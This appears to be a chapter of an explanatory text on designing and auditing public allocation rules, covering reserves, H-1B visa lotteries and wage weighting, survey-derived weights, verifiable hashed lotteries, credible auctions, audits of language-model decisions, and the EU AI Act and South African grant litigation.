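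A strict order suits facts that nothing else should outweigh, but it lets a tiny difference in urgency override decades of waiting. A weighted score avoids this by setting how much urgency a year of waiting is worth. Officials may be uncomfortable publishing that rate, but every weighted score has one. A constraint protects a group regardless of the other calculations, and its effect on the total urgency served is easy to calculate. Here the total falls from 17 to 11. A constraint can also be impossible to meet, so the office must decide in advance what to do if nobody has waited six years.

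### Reserves and the order of filling

One common constraint is a *reserve*, a set number of units that the administrator holds for a named group. Reserves attracted new interest in 2020, when hospitals feared running out of ventilators. Many American guidelines ranked all patients by a single points score based mainly on their chances of survival. Planners in Minnesota and New York had earlier considered putting essential workers first but rejected the idea, partly because those workers might use all the ventilators.

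The economists Parag Pathak, Tayfun Sönmez, Utku Ünver and Bumin Yenmez proposed dividing the supply into reserves instead, each with its own ranking. A hospital with ten ventilators could allocate seven by chance of survival and give essential workers priority for the other three. Sönmez describes how several American jurisdictions later used reserves to allocate Covid vaccines, and how Massachusetts used them for antibody treatments.

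The size of a reserve doesn't alone determine how much it helps. Suppose a city has six flats, three of them reserved for group R. A lottery ranks the applicants R1, N1, R2, N2, R3, N3, R4, N4, R5, where N marks people outside the group.

| Order of filling | Who gets a flat | Flats for group R |
|---|---|---|
| No reserve | R1, N1, R2, N2, R3, N3 | 3 |
| Reserved flats first | R1, R2, R3, then N1, N2, N3 | 3 |
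| One reserved flat, the open flats, then the other two reserved | R1, then N1, R2, N2, then R3, R4 | 4 |
| Open flats first | R1, N1, R2, then R3, R4, R5 | 5 |

If the city fills the reserved flats first, group R gains nothing from the reserve. The members with the best lottery numbers use up the reserved flats and the rest do badly in the open draw, as with Boston's school places for neighbours. If the city fills the open flats first, R1 and R2 win two of them, and the reserved flats go to people who would otherwise have missed out or nearly missed out.

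Sönmez shows that whenever there is one protected group and one common ranking, filling a reserved unit later never reduces the number of group members who win, and often increases it. Economists call the policy a *minimum guarantee* when reserved units are filled first and an *over-and-above* reserve when open units are filled first. Either can be reasonable. A city might want to guarantee group R at least three flats, or to add three flats to whatever the group wins in open competition. The phrase "three flats reserved for group R" could describe either policy. The third row of the table is a compromise like the one Boston's school officials favoured in 2013, after learning how their software filled places.

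The same ambiguity affects large programmes. *Do Black and Indigenous Communities Receive their Fair Share of Vaccines* (2020) models a reserve for disadvantaged areas under American pandemic guidelines. At one stage of the rollout, these areas would get 30 per cent of doses without a reserve. An over-and-above reserve of 20 per cent, which adds to their share of the remaining doses, would raise this to 44 per cent (20 + 0.8 × 30). A minimum guarantee of 20 per cent would have no effect at that stage, because the areas already get more. With the over-and-above reserve, everyone eligible in these areas has a dose by the time the country has distributed 230 million. If the reserve is doubled to 40 per cent, this happens by 175 million.

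A specification also has to cover reserved units that nobody eligible wants. *How to De-Reserves Reserves* (2021) studies this problem in admissions to India's technical colleges, which reserve places for disadvantaged castes and tribes. If colleges can't fill some of these places, they may convert them to open places to avoid waste. In a 2011 case, India's Supreme Court required colleges to offer one group's places to all its qualified members before converting any. But *Reconciling Affirmative Action and Merit in India* (2026) points out that the ruling didn't specify when to fill the converted places, which changes who gets in.

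To see why, suppose a city has one open flat, one reserved for group R and one reserved for group T. Nobody from group T applies, so the city converts that group's flat to an open one. The lottery order is R1, R2, N1, R3, where N1 is in neither group. If the city fills the converted flat right after the open one, R1 and R2 get those two flats and R3 gets the one reserved for group R. If it fills the converted flat last, R1 gets the open flat, R2 gets the reserved one and N1 gets the converted one.

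### The American visa lottery

The H-1B visa lets American employers hire foreign workers for specialised jobs. Since 2004 the law has allowed 65,000 new visas a year for all qualified applicants and another 20,000 for people with an advanced degree from an American university. According to a government notice from 2005, "Congress did not specify any procedures for implementation." US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) therefore had to decide the order in which to allocate the visas.

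The US H-1B visa program has used four rules. *Immigration Lottery Design* (Pathak, Rees-Jones and Sönmez, 2025) compares them using the average number of applicants from fiscal years 2013 to 2017, which was 137,017 without an American advanced degree and 55,900 with one.

| Fiscal years | How USCIS ordered applicants | Visas filled first | Estimated visas for advanced-degree holders |
|---|---|---|---|
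| 2005 | One order, by date of arrival | Open | 38,834 |
| 2006–08 | One order, by date of arrival | Reserved | 24,630 |
| 2009–19 | Two separate lotteries | Reserved | 33,495 |
| From 2020 | Two separate lotteries | Open | 38,834 |

Advanced-degree holders made up 29 per cent of applicants. If USCIS fills the open visas first, they win 29 per cent of the 65,000, or 18,834, plus the 20,000 reserved visas. If it fills the reserved visas first and uses the same lottery order for both groups of visas, they win 29 per cent of all 85,000, just as they would without a reserve. If it fills the reserved visas first but runs a separate lottery for each group, advanced-degree holders who lose the reserved draw get new numbers for the open draw. They are then 21 per cent of the remaining applicants and win 13,495 of the open visas, in addition to the 20,000 reserved ones.

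All four rules meet the law's basic requirements. They give reserved visas only to people with the required degrees, leave no visa unused while a qualified person wants it, and respect the order of applicants. Yet the choice of rule moves about 14,000 visas a year from one group to the other.

The last change, which the Trump administration made deliberately to favour advanced degrees, is the best known. USCIS expected it to move up to 5,340 visas. The changes of 2006 and 2009 moved more, about 14,200 and 8,900, but the agency apparently made them for practical reasons and gave them little publicity. In 2009 it was responding to a year in which more than 150,000 petitions had arrived on the same day. Even with more publicity, the public may not have noticed the consequences. Pathak and colleagues describe an online experiment in which about 40 per cent of a representative American sample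 chose between reserve systems as if the order of filling made no difference.

### Weighting the visa draw by wage

In 2021 the outgoing Trump administration tried to replace the random draw for H-1B visas with a ranking by wage level. The Department of Homeland Security's *Modification of Registration Requirement for Petitioners Seeking to File Cap-Subject H-1B Petitions* (2021) would have selected people from the highest of four wage levels first, drawing at random only within a level. A court struck the rule down before it took effect.

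The current rule, the Department of Homeland Security's *Weighted Selection Process for Registrants and Petitioners* (2025), uses weights instead. Under this rule, in force since 27 February 2026, a person at the top wage level gets four entries in the draw, and people at the levels below get three, two and one. A job's wage level depends on how its pay compares with pay for the same occupation in the same area, so a well-paid programmer in an expensive city may get fewer entries than a lower-paid worker in another field.

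As in the weighted draw for several doses of a drug, the final chances are closer together than the weights. In a large pool,

chance with k entries = 1 − (1 − chance with one entry)ᵏ.

If someone with one entry has a 15 per cent chance, people with two, three and four entries have chances of 28, 39 and 48 per cent. If there are enough visas to give the person with one entry a 50 per cent chance, the person with four has a 94 per cent chance, which is less than twice as high.

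Much of the regulation closes loopholes that employers could exploit. If several employers register the same person, USCIS uses the lowest wage level among the offers, so an inflated offer from a friendly company doesn't help. It does the same if the job covers several places or the employer states a pay range. If no wage data exist for the job, the employer must use official guidance to choose a level based on the job's requirements. People who lose the draw stay on reserve for the rest of the year in case USCIS needs more names. Employers can't swap in another worker after winning. Officials may accept some later changes, such as a new surname after marriage or a replacement for a stolen passport, but they have no power under the regulation to add entries for a deserving applicant.

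USCIS used the weighted draw for the first time in spring 2026, for jobs starting from October. Hindustan Times' *H-1B visa update* (2026) reported in July that the agency had filled the year's quota and wouldn't hold a second draw. The rule was still in force in mid-October, according to a Congressional Research Service assessment covered in IANS's *US report flags sweeping H-1B restrictions* (2026).

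The effect of the weights on who applied would be hard to isolate, because in September 2025 the government had also imposed a $100,000 fee on employers bringing in new workers from abroad. CBS News' *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas* reports that a federal judge ruled against the fee in June 2026. In August the Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) proposed another fee of $103,265 for every petition that counts towards the annual limits, so employers would have to win a draw and also pay the fee.

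The weights also depend on wage levels that the Department of Labor sets separately. IANS reports that in March the department proposed raising the lowest level from about the 17th percentile of comparable local pay to the 34th, with large increases at higher levels too. A job that gets two entries today might then get only one, even if the rules of the draw stayed the same. A specification should therefore name the version of any outside table it uses and state what happens if the table changes.

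### Asking people for the weights

The wage weights of four, three, two and one came from officials, but researchers have tried to derive weights from the judgements of the public or the people affected.

Rachel Freedman and colleagues did this for kidney exchange in 2020, using the 289 people from the last section who chose between eight kinds of patient. They turned the choices into weights with a standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model:

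chance that people choose A over B = A's weight ÷ (A's weight + B's weight).

A healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank had a weight of 1, and an otherwise identical 70-year-old had a weight of about 0.07. The formula therefore predicts that people would choose the younger patient 93 per cent of the time.

Freedman and colleagues used these weights only to break ties. Their program first found the largest possible number of transplants, then used the weights to choose among the sets of exchanges that reached it. In simulations, the kinds of patient that people favoured got kidneys more often and the others less often, while the total number of transplants did not fall. If the program had instead chosen the exchanges with the highest total weight, one transplant for the 30-year-old would have counted for more than 14 transplants for 70-year-olds. Few of the people surveyed would have accepted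 that, and nobody had asked them about it. A weight that predicts choices between two patients doesn't measure how many patients of one kind should count as much as one patient of another.

WeBuildAI, a 2019 project by Min Kyung Lee and colleagues, kept people's views separate instead of averaging them. It worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that passes surplus food to local organisations. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff each built a model of their own views by choosing between pairs of possible recipients or by setting points directly. For each donation, every model ranked the recipients and gave them points by rank. The participants chose to give the staff's models the most influence.

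Participants felt that the models represented their beliefs, and the combined ranking distributed past donations more fairly than the charity's dispatchers had. The process also exposed inconsistencies in how staff made decisions. But the group was small, and people who volunteer hours to build a model may not be typical.

In 2022 Raphael Koster and colleagues used a neural network to design a whole allocation rule. In their game, four players with unequal amounts of money chose how much to put into a common pot, which grew by 60 per cent before a rule divided it among them. The researchers trained the network on simulated players to find a rule that people would vote for.

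Suppose there are only two players. One has 10 coins and contributes 5, and the other has 2 and contributes both. The pot grows from 7 coins to 11.2.

| Rule for dividing the pot | Player who gave 5 of 10 | Player who gave 2 of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| In proportion to the coins given | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| In proportion to the fraction given | 3.7 | 7.5 |

The network's rule resembled the last row, but it gave almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half of what they had. It won majority votes against rules that people had designed. However, the game involved small sums, and players can't read the rule when a network computes the shares.

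A 2025 study by Koster's group dealt with that problem in a game about managing a shared resource. The researchers examined what a trained network did and wrote a simpler, explainable rule that behaved similarly. Players preferred the simpler rule. An administrator could likewise use AI to search for a good rule that people then read, amend and adopt.

### Are people's answers good enough?

People's moral judgements aren't entirely stable. In ten sessions over two weeks, Kyle Boerstler and colleagues (2024) asked the same people the same questions about who should get a kidney. In controversial cases, people changed their answers about 10 to 18 per cent of the time, and more often when they found the choice difficult. A survey that asks each question once will miss these changes. Asking several times gives steadier weights and shows which claims people regard as nearly equal. For those claims,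 a lottery may be better than a precise score.

Some people's reasoning may not fit a set of weights. Someone might ignore a patient's drinking unless it continued after the diagnosis, and then treat it as decisive. A model that adds up points will average these two attitudes and so describe neither accurately. Letting people write their own rules, as WeBuildAI did, reduces this problem but takes more of their time.

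A majority can also set the weights in its own favor. In Koster's game, poorer players could outnumber a richer one and vote for a rule that took most of the richer player's contribution. The method of counting votes makes some difference. Suppose three of five models rank a shelter first, a food pantry second and a school third, while the other two rank the pantry first, the school second and the shelter last. The shelter wins if only first choices count. If a first place earns two points and a second place one, the pantry wins by 7 to 6 because nobody ranks it last. But no voting method protects a group that everyone else ranks last. Protecting that group requires a limit outside the vote, such as a reserve or a ban on using race or disability against an applicant.

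Who answers also matters. Freedman's participants were American internet users, most of whom presumably did not need a kidney. People on the waiting list know more about what waiting is like, but each has an interest in the result. A panel of randomly chosen members of the public who hear from patients and doctors before answering would address both problems better than an open online survey. But like any survey, it could only advise the people who set the policy.

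### Who should have the power to choose

A body that the public can hold to account, such as a legislature, a city council or an elected school board, should make the decision. It can't debate every line of code, so it needs a way to tell policy choices from administrative details. The trial run that school boards need before they vote on a priority can serve as a test. If different people win under different options, the choice is a matter of policy and the body should vote on it. By this test, the order of filling H-1B visas was a policy choice in 2006, even though the agency treated it as an administrative detail.

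An AI system could help a good deal with drafting the rule. It could look for gaps by inventing cases in which two reasonable readings of a draft produce different winners, without having any say over which result is fairer.

Now suppose the council adopts a points list but tells the AI system to depart from it whenever fairness requires. A family with 22 points might lose a flat to one with 19, and neither could have predicted it. The points list would not bind the system, and the model's judgments of fairness would decide who gets a flat. Those judgments could change with the next software update, as they did when researchers switched models in the tests on homeless households.

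Defenders of discretion can reply that no list covers every case. A family whose home burned down last night may have no documents and no points. Human caseworkers bend rules in such cases, and people are often glad they do. But a caseworker who bends a rule affects a few families and can be asked to justify it, while the way a model handles exceptions affects every applicant at once.

The exceptions clause can cover the family's fire without letting the system change the rule. The system flags the family's file, and a named official decides and records the reason. If similar cases keep coming up, the council can add points for them. The official should also settle unclear wording. If a landlord's text message might count as notice to leave, the official should decide once whether it does, and the system should then apply that answer to every household in the round, including those already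 scored.

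## How can outsiders check that the rule was followed?

A city can publish a precise rule for allocating its flats and then not follow it. In Chicago, the school board's inspector general checked more than 18,200 elementary-school admissions from 2016–17, and nearly 6,900 failed. Some may have failed only because paperwork was missing, but *A Theory of Auditability for Allocation Mechanisms* (Grigoryan and Möller, 2023) quotes the inspector's findings that many principals didn't know the rules and others knowingly broke them. One principal had improperly admitted her own four children, a niece and a nephew. In Boston in 2020, a student's tutor discovered that the school district had wrongly stopped many students from applying to its exam schools.

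### Three audits

Auditors can check whether the office followed its rule, whether the rule has the effects the office promised, or whether the office chose the right goal, and each check requires different records.

| Audit | Question | Records it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Did the office follow its stated rule? | The rule in force that day, the applicant list, each file as it then stood, the random numbers, every offer and refusal, and the reason for every exception |
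| Effects | Does the rule do what the office said it would? | Who applied, won and actually received the good, by group, and how winners and losers fared afterwards |
| Goal | Did the office choose the right aim? | The options it considered, its reasons for using one measure as a stand-in for another, and who took part in the decision |

An allocation can pass one audit and fail another. Observers at Pittsburgh's antibody lottery could confirm that the draw was fair, but only delivery records showed how few of the Black winners received the drug. Compliance records showed that some kidneys were transplanted out of sequence. Neither kind of record would have shown that predicted cost was the wrong measure of illness, because the hospitals followed their formula and it predicted cost well.

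Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, warn that an audit can certify an unfair policy if it starts after the institution has chosen its goal. They want auditors to ask who defined the problem, who controls the system, who gains, who bears the errors, and who can contest a decision. People disagree about what is fair, so an audit of the goal can't end in a simple pass, but it can establish that someone with the authority to choose the goal did so knowingly.

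Individual complaints can't replace an effects audit. A tenant who is refused can't tell whether the office refuses people like her twice as often as others. The Federation of American Scientists' *FairCare Verification* (2026) describes this problem in Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes, where civil rights enforcement relies largely on individual complaints.

### A lottery that anyone can rerun

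Lotteries are the easiest mechanism to cheat in, because any result looks possible. They can also be the easiest to check, with the help of a *cryptographic fingerprint*, or hash. This is a short string of characters that a published formula computes from a file. If anyone changes one letter of the file, the formula gives a completely different string, and a sound formula makes it impractical to build a second file with the same one. A checkable draw works like this:

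1. The office closes applications and sends each eligible household its own reference number.
2. It puts the reference numbers in a file, adds the program that will pick the winners, and publishes the fingerprint of the whole file.
3. It names a future public random number that nobody can predict or control, such as the winning numbers in next Saturday's national lottery.
4. Once that number is out, the program uses it to pick the winners.
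5. The office releases the file. Anyone can recompute the fingerprint to confirm that nothing has changed, and then rerun the program.

Suppose seven households, numbered 0 to 6, want one flat. The program divides the public number by the number of households and takes the remainder. If the public number is 4,815, the remainder is 6, so household 6 wins. An official who saw that number first could add an eighth household, numbered 7, which would win because the remainder would then be 7. The earlier fingerprint would expose the change. For a draw with many winners, the program can use the public number as the starting point for a shuffle, since the same starting point always produces the same order.

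The office should release the reference numbers before the draw if they reveal nothing private, so that a household missing from the list can object in time. It also has to say in advance what happens if it cancels a draw, because otherwise an official could find excuses to repeat the draw until a friend wins. If 100 of 1,000 applicants win each draw, the friend has a better than even chance of winning at least once in seven draws.

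A fingerprint doesn't prove that the applicants are real, but an auditor can look for fakes by picking 60 of the 1,000 reference numbers at random and tracing each to a household. If 50 of the 1,000 belong to invented households, the auditor has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them.

### Checking the totals

Outsiders who can't rerun a draw can still check whether its results are plausible. Suppose 1,000 people apply for 100 flats, and 200 of the applicants belong to a particular group. A fair draw gives the group 20 wins on average, but the number varies from draw to draw. Its standard deviation, a measure of the usual distance from the average, is

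√(100 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 900/999) ≈ 3.8.

If the group wins only 8 flats, that is 12 below the average, or about 3.2 standard deviations. A fair lottery would give the group 8 or fewer flats about once in 2,000 draws, so the auditor should ask for the records.

The auditor should choose which groups to test before the draw, because someone who tests 100 groups afterwards has roughly a 5 per cent chance of finding a result this extreme even if the draw was fair. The test can also miss a modest bias. If the group won 17 flats in one draw, an auditor could not distinguish that from bad luck, but an average of 17 over 12 such draws would leave it 36 wins short of the expected total, or about 2.7 standard deviations. No test of totals will catch an official who adds one cousin to the list of winners.

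### What applicants can check for themselves

Grigoryan and Möller measure how many applicants would have to share information to catch a wrong result. Each applicant knows only their own preferences, priority and result. For any wrong result, there is a smallest group whose combined information proves that the rule couldn't have produced it. The *auditability index* of a mechanism is the size of that group in the worst case, so a low index is better.

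Grigoryan and Möller, in *Auditability in School Choice*, show that if people choose in a publicly known order, some pair of them can prove any mistake (an index of two). The first person in the order to get the wrong flat should have received their favourite of those left, because everyone ahead of them got the right one. Someone later in the order must have that flat, and together the two can prove the mistake.

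The index is also two for the Boston rule, which makes every school acceptance final, but for deferred acceptance it equals the number of applicants. The earlier school example shows why. Student 1 prefers B to A, and student 2 prefers A to B. School A's priority order is 1, 3, 2, and school B's is 2, 1, 3. Suppose student 3 now ranks C first, so deferred acceptance would give all three students their first choice, but the district mistakenly sends student 1 to A and student 2 to B.

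Students 1 and 2 compare letters and find that each has a place at the other's favourite school. They can't be sure this is a mistake, because it would have been the correct result if student 3 had ranked A first and set off a chain of displacements. Only student 3 can rule that out. Student 3 would also need both of them to prove the mistake, since a missing student might have ranked the schools differently.

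This result describes a worst case. Two students can expose any mistake that creates justified envy, and many real mistakes would. The result would be a poor reason to go back to the Boston rule, since a district can hire an auditor who sees all the rankings. But it is a reason to allocate flats by drawing a random order and letting people choose in turn, which is strategy-proof as well as easy to check. If the office publishes the order and the flat each reference number took, an applicant only has to look for anyone later in the order who got a flat the applicant wanted more than their own.

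Kidney exchange is harder to check. Grigoryan and Möller show that a rule based on top trading cycles has an index of two only if at most two people at a time own everything still available. In kidney exchange every patient starts with a donor, so patients would need an outside auditor.

A school district can also publish *cutoffs*, the lowest priority score each school admitted. If a school's cutoff is 62, a student with a score of 65 who preferred it to the school she got knows that something went wrong. *Improving Transparency and Verifiability in School Admissions* (Hakimov and Raghavan, 2026) shows that cutoffs let students verify their own match without seeing anyone else's rankings. Cutoffs don't prove that the district used the procedure it promised. The mistaken swap in the earlier example would pass this test, because neither student's priority is high enough for the school they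 wanted.

Hakimov and Raghavan propose publishing cutoffs and also having students apply to one school at a time, so that they learn from each reply. They found strong support for both methods in a laboratory experiment. For districts that reserve seats, *Verifiable affirmative action in school admissions* (2025) uses separate cutoffs for open and reserved seats. Students can use these cutoffs and the published rule to check which kind of seat they hold.

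### Auctioneers who could cheat unseen

In a *second-price auction*, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Bidders can safely bid what the good is worth to them, but they have to trust the auctioneer. If the top bids are £100 and £80, the auctioneer can tell the winner that the second bid was £99 and collect £19 extra. *Credible Auctions* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) cites an auctioneer in Connecticut who admitted charging an elderly customer his full postal bid on every lot, even when the next bid was much lower.

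Akbarpour and Li call an auction *credible* if the auctioneer can't gain by cheating in a way that no bidder could detect. They assume that the auctioneer wants revenue, speaks to each bidder privately and charges only winners. Under these conditions, a revenue-maximizing auction can't be sealed-bid, strategy-proof and credible at once.

| Auction | Sealed bids | Strategy-proof | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
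| Winner pays their own bid | Yes | No | Yes |
| Winner pays the second-highest bid | Yes | Yes | No |
| Price rises until one bidder is left | No | Yes | Yes |

The rising-price auction is credible because an auctioneer who invents a bid to push up the price risks losing the last real bidder. It is the safest of the three for a city selling to inexperienced families. The credibility of the auction in the first row is less robust. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (2025) finds that this auction stops being credible if only the seller knows what giving up the good would cost, because the seller can then gain by manipulating the minimum price. Publishing the minimum before any bids arrive should help.

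*Credible, Optimal Auctions via Public Broadcast* (2023) describes earlier work that used cryptography to make a strategy-proof auction credible, assuming nobody can break the codes. It also studies auctions in which bidders can broadcast messages to everyone, since an auctioneer who carries all the messages can alter them.

### When applicants see their lottery number early

New York breaks ties for school places with a random number for each student. Since 2022 the city has told families this number before applications are due, partly to comply with the state's freedom of information law. Families can use it to check their result, and researchers have gathered numbers from volunteers to study how the system works. Knowing the number also changes how families apply. One Manhattan mother learned that her daughter had a good number and moved more desirable schools to the top of the list.

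Huang and Zhang (2025), in *Making school choice lotteries transparent*, argue for telling students their lottery numbers before they apply when families can list only a few schools, because students with bad numbers can then avoid wasting their choices. If all students rank the schools the same way, this early disclosure always increases the number of places filled. Naghizadeh and Wang (2026), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Information*, show that it can reduce that number if students' rankings differ, and can lower total welfare even if they are the same.

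In one example, three students compete for places at three schools. Each school has one place, and each student can apply to only one school. Each student has an 80 per cent chance of being selective and valuing the schools at 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01. Otherwise the student is flexible and values them at 0.65, 0.34 and 0.01.

| What students know | Average share of students who get a place | Average total welfare |
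|---|---|---|
| Their exact number | 100% | 1.00 |
| Whether they are in the top two or last | 67% | 1.01 |
| Nothing | 49% | 1.13 |

If students know their lottery numbers when they apply, each applies to a different school and everyone gets a place, but a flexible student with the best number takes the place at the popular school. If students don't know their numbers, flexible students avoid that school, which leaves the place to somebody who values it more.

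Knowing lottery numbers before applying matters less as families list more schools, and it makes no difference if everyone ranks every school. New York removed its limit of 12 choices for students entering in autumn 2025, although few families can research hundreds of schools. Where the law doesn't require early disclosure, a city could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of all the numbers before applications open and reveal the numbers after they close. Families could then check the draw without being able to plan around it.

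### Checking a language model's judgements

Unlike ordinary software, a language model may give a different answer when an auditor reruns it on the same file, so an office that uses one to judge claims has to keep more records. For every decision it should log the model's exact version and settings, the instructions, the file as the model received it, the answer, and any change a person made. Ragnedda and Ruiu say that public contracts should guarantee access to change logs and independent testing. The contract should also forbid the supplier from replacing the model during a round.

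If the office uses a model only to read landlords' letters, it can save the model's answers in the fingerprinted file before ordinary software adds up the points. Outsiders can then use the saved answers to rerun all the later steps exactly, and they can test the model separately.

Suppose the auditor first resubmits 1,000 letters to the model unchanged, and 30 answers change because of the model's ordinary inconsistency. The auditor then changes one fact that shouldn't matter, such as the tenant's surname, and 90 answers change. The extra 60 are far more than chance would explain. The auditor should then check whether the changes mostly hurt people with one kind of surname. If the model compares households in pairs, the auditor should also reverse the order in which they appear and calculate the consistency coefficient.

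A model could still infer a tenant's background from an address or writing style after the auditor changes the surname, so the auditor also needs to compare results across groups.

The model's written explanation can sound reasonable whatever caused the decision, so it doesn't prove the cause. An auditor can treat it as a claim to test. If the explanation cites a court order, the auditor can remove the order from the file and see whether the decision changes.

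### What the law requires

The preamble to the EU's AI Act mentions housing assistance among the public benefits that its high-risk rules cover. The Act also treats systems as high-risk if they decide school admissions, assign pupils to schools or rank patients in emergency care. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) points out that the high-risk rules don't cover every system in these areas. A program that only adds up points under rules written by people may not be "AI" under the Act, even if much depends on it.

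Besides human oversight, the requirements for these systems include logs and documentation of how the system works. Public bodies must also assess the risks to people's rights before using one. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

European data protection law restricts decisions that software makes alone and that significantly affect someone. Where the law allows such decisions, people can usually contest them and ask for a human review. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a housing score might count as the decision if officials almost always follow it, even if an official signs the letter.

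A South African case tests what a constitution requires. The Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month to people with almost no income. Regulations in 2022 limited applications to an online system that checked bank accounts and government databases. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley explains in *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (Wits University, 2026) that the system could treat any bank deposit as income, including a loan or money received for somebody else. The number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million by 2022, but this doesn't show how many of the people who lost the grant were eligible.

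In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria struck down several of the regulations, including those on bank and database checks, and ordered the government to accept applications in person. The government, which had defended the bank checks as among the most accurate available, appealed. It warned that expanding the grant could cost up to R139 billion a year (Damons, 2026, *South Africa: Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant*). The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. It had not ruled by 25 November (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*).

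### Privacy and appeals

The records needed for an audit include diagnoses, debts and histories of abuse, so an office can't publish them all. Removing names may not be enough to protect privacy. If only one wheelchair user applied for a building, publishing the lowest score among wheelchair users reveals that person's score. The office can publish the rule, the reference numbers and totals for larger groups. It can also send each applicant their own full record and give an independent auditor access to the rest. Grigoryan and Möller note that a low auditability index also protects privacy, because fewer people have to reveal private information to prove a mistake.

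Applicants are often the only people who can spot a wrong fact in their own file, so the refusal letter should list the facts the office used and the points it gave for each. A mother of three could then see if her file records only two children.

An appeal must be able to change the decision. In the South African case, the applicants told the appeal court that the database checks had a 33 per cent error rate and that 99 per cent of appeals failed, as Roberts (2026) reports in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*. These figures come from one side, but if they are even roughly right, appeals corrected few of the mistakes. An appeal that repeats the same bank check will count the same loan as income again. A person who can change the result should look at new evidence, and applicants without a phone or internet access need a way to appeal on paper or in person.

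By the time an appeal succeeds, another family may be living in the flat. Evicting them would punish people who did nothing wrong, so the office should offer the next suitable flat to an applicant who would have won under the points list. If the office wrongly left an applicant out of a lottery, that applicant lost only a chance of winning. If the chance was one in ten, the fair remedy is a separate draw that gives the applicant a one-in-ten chance of getting the next flat.
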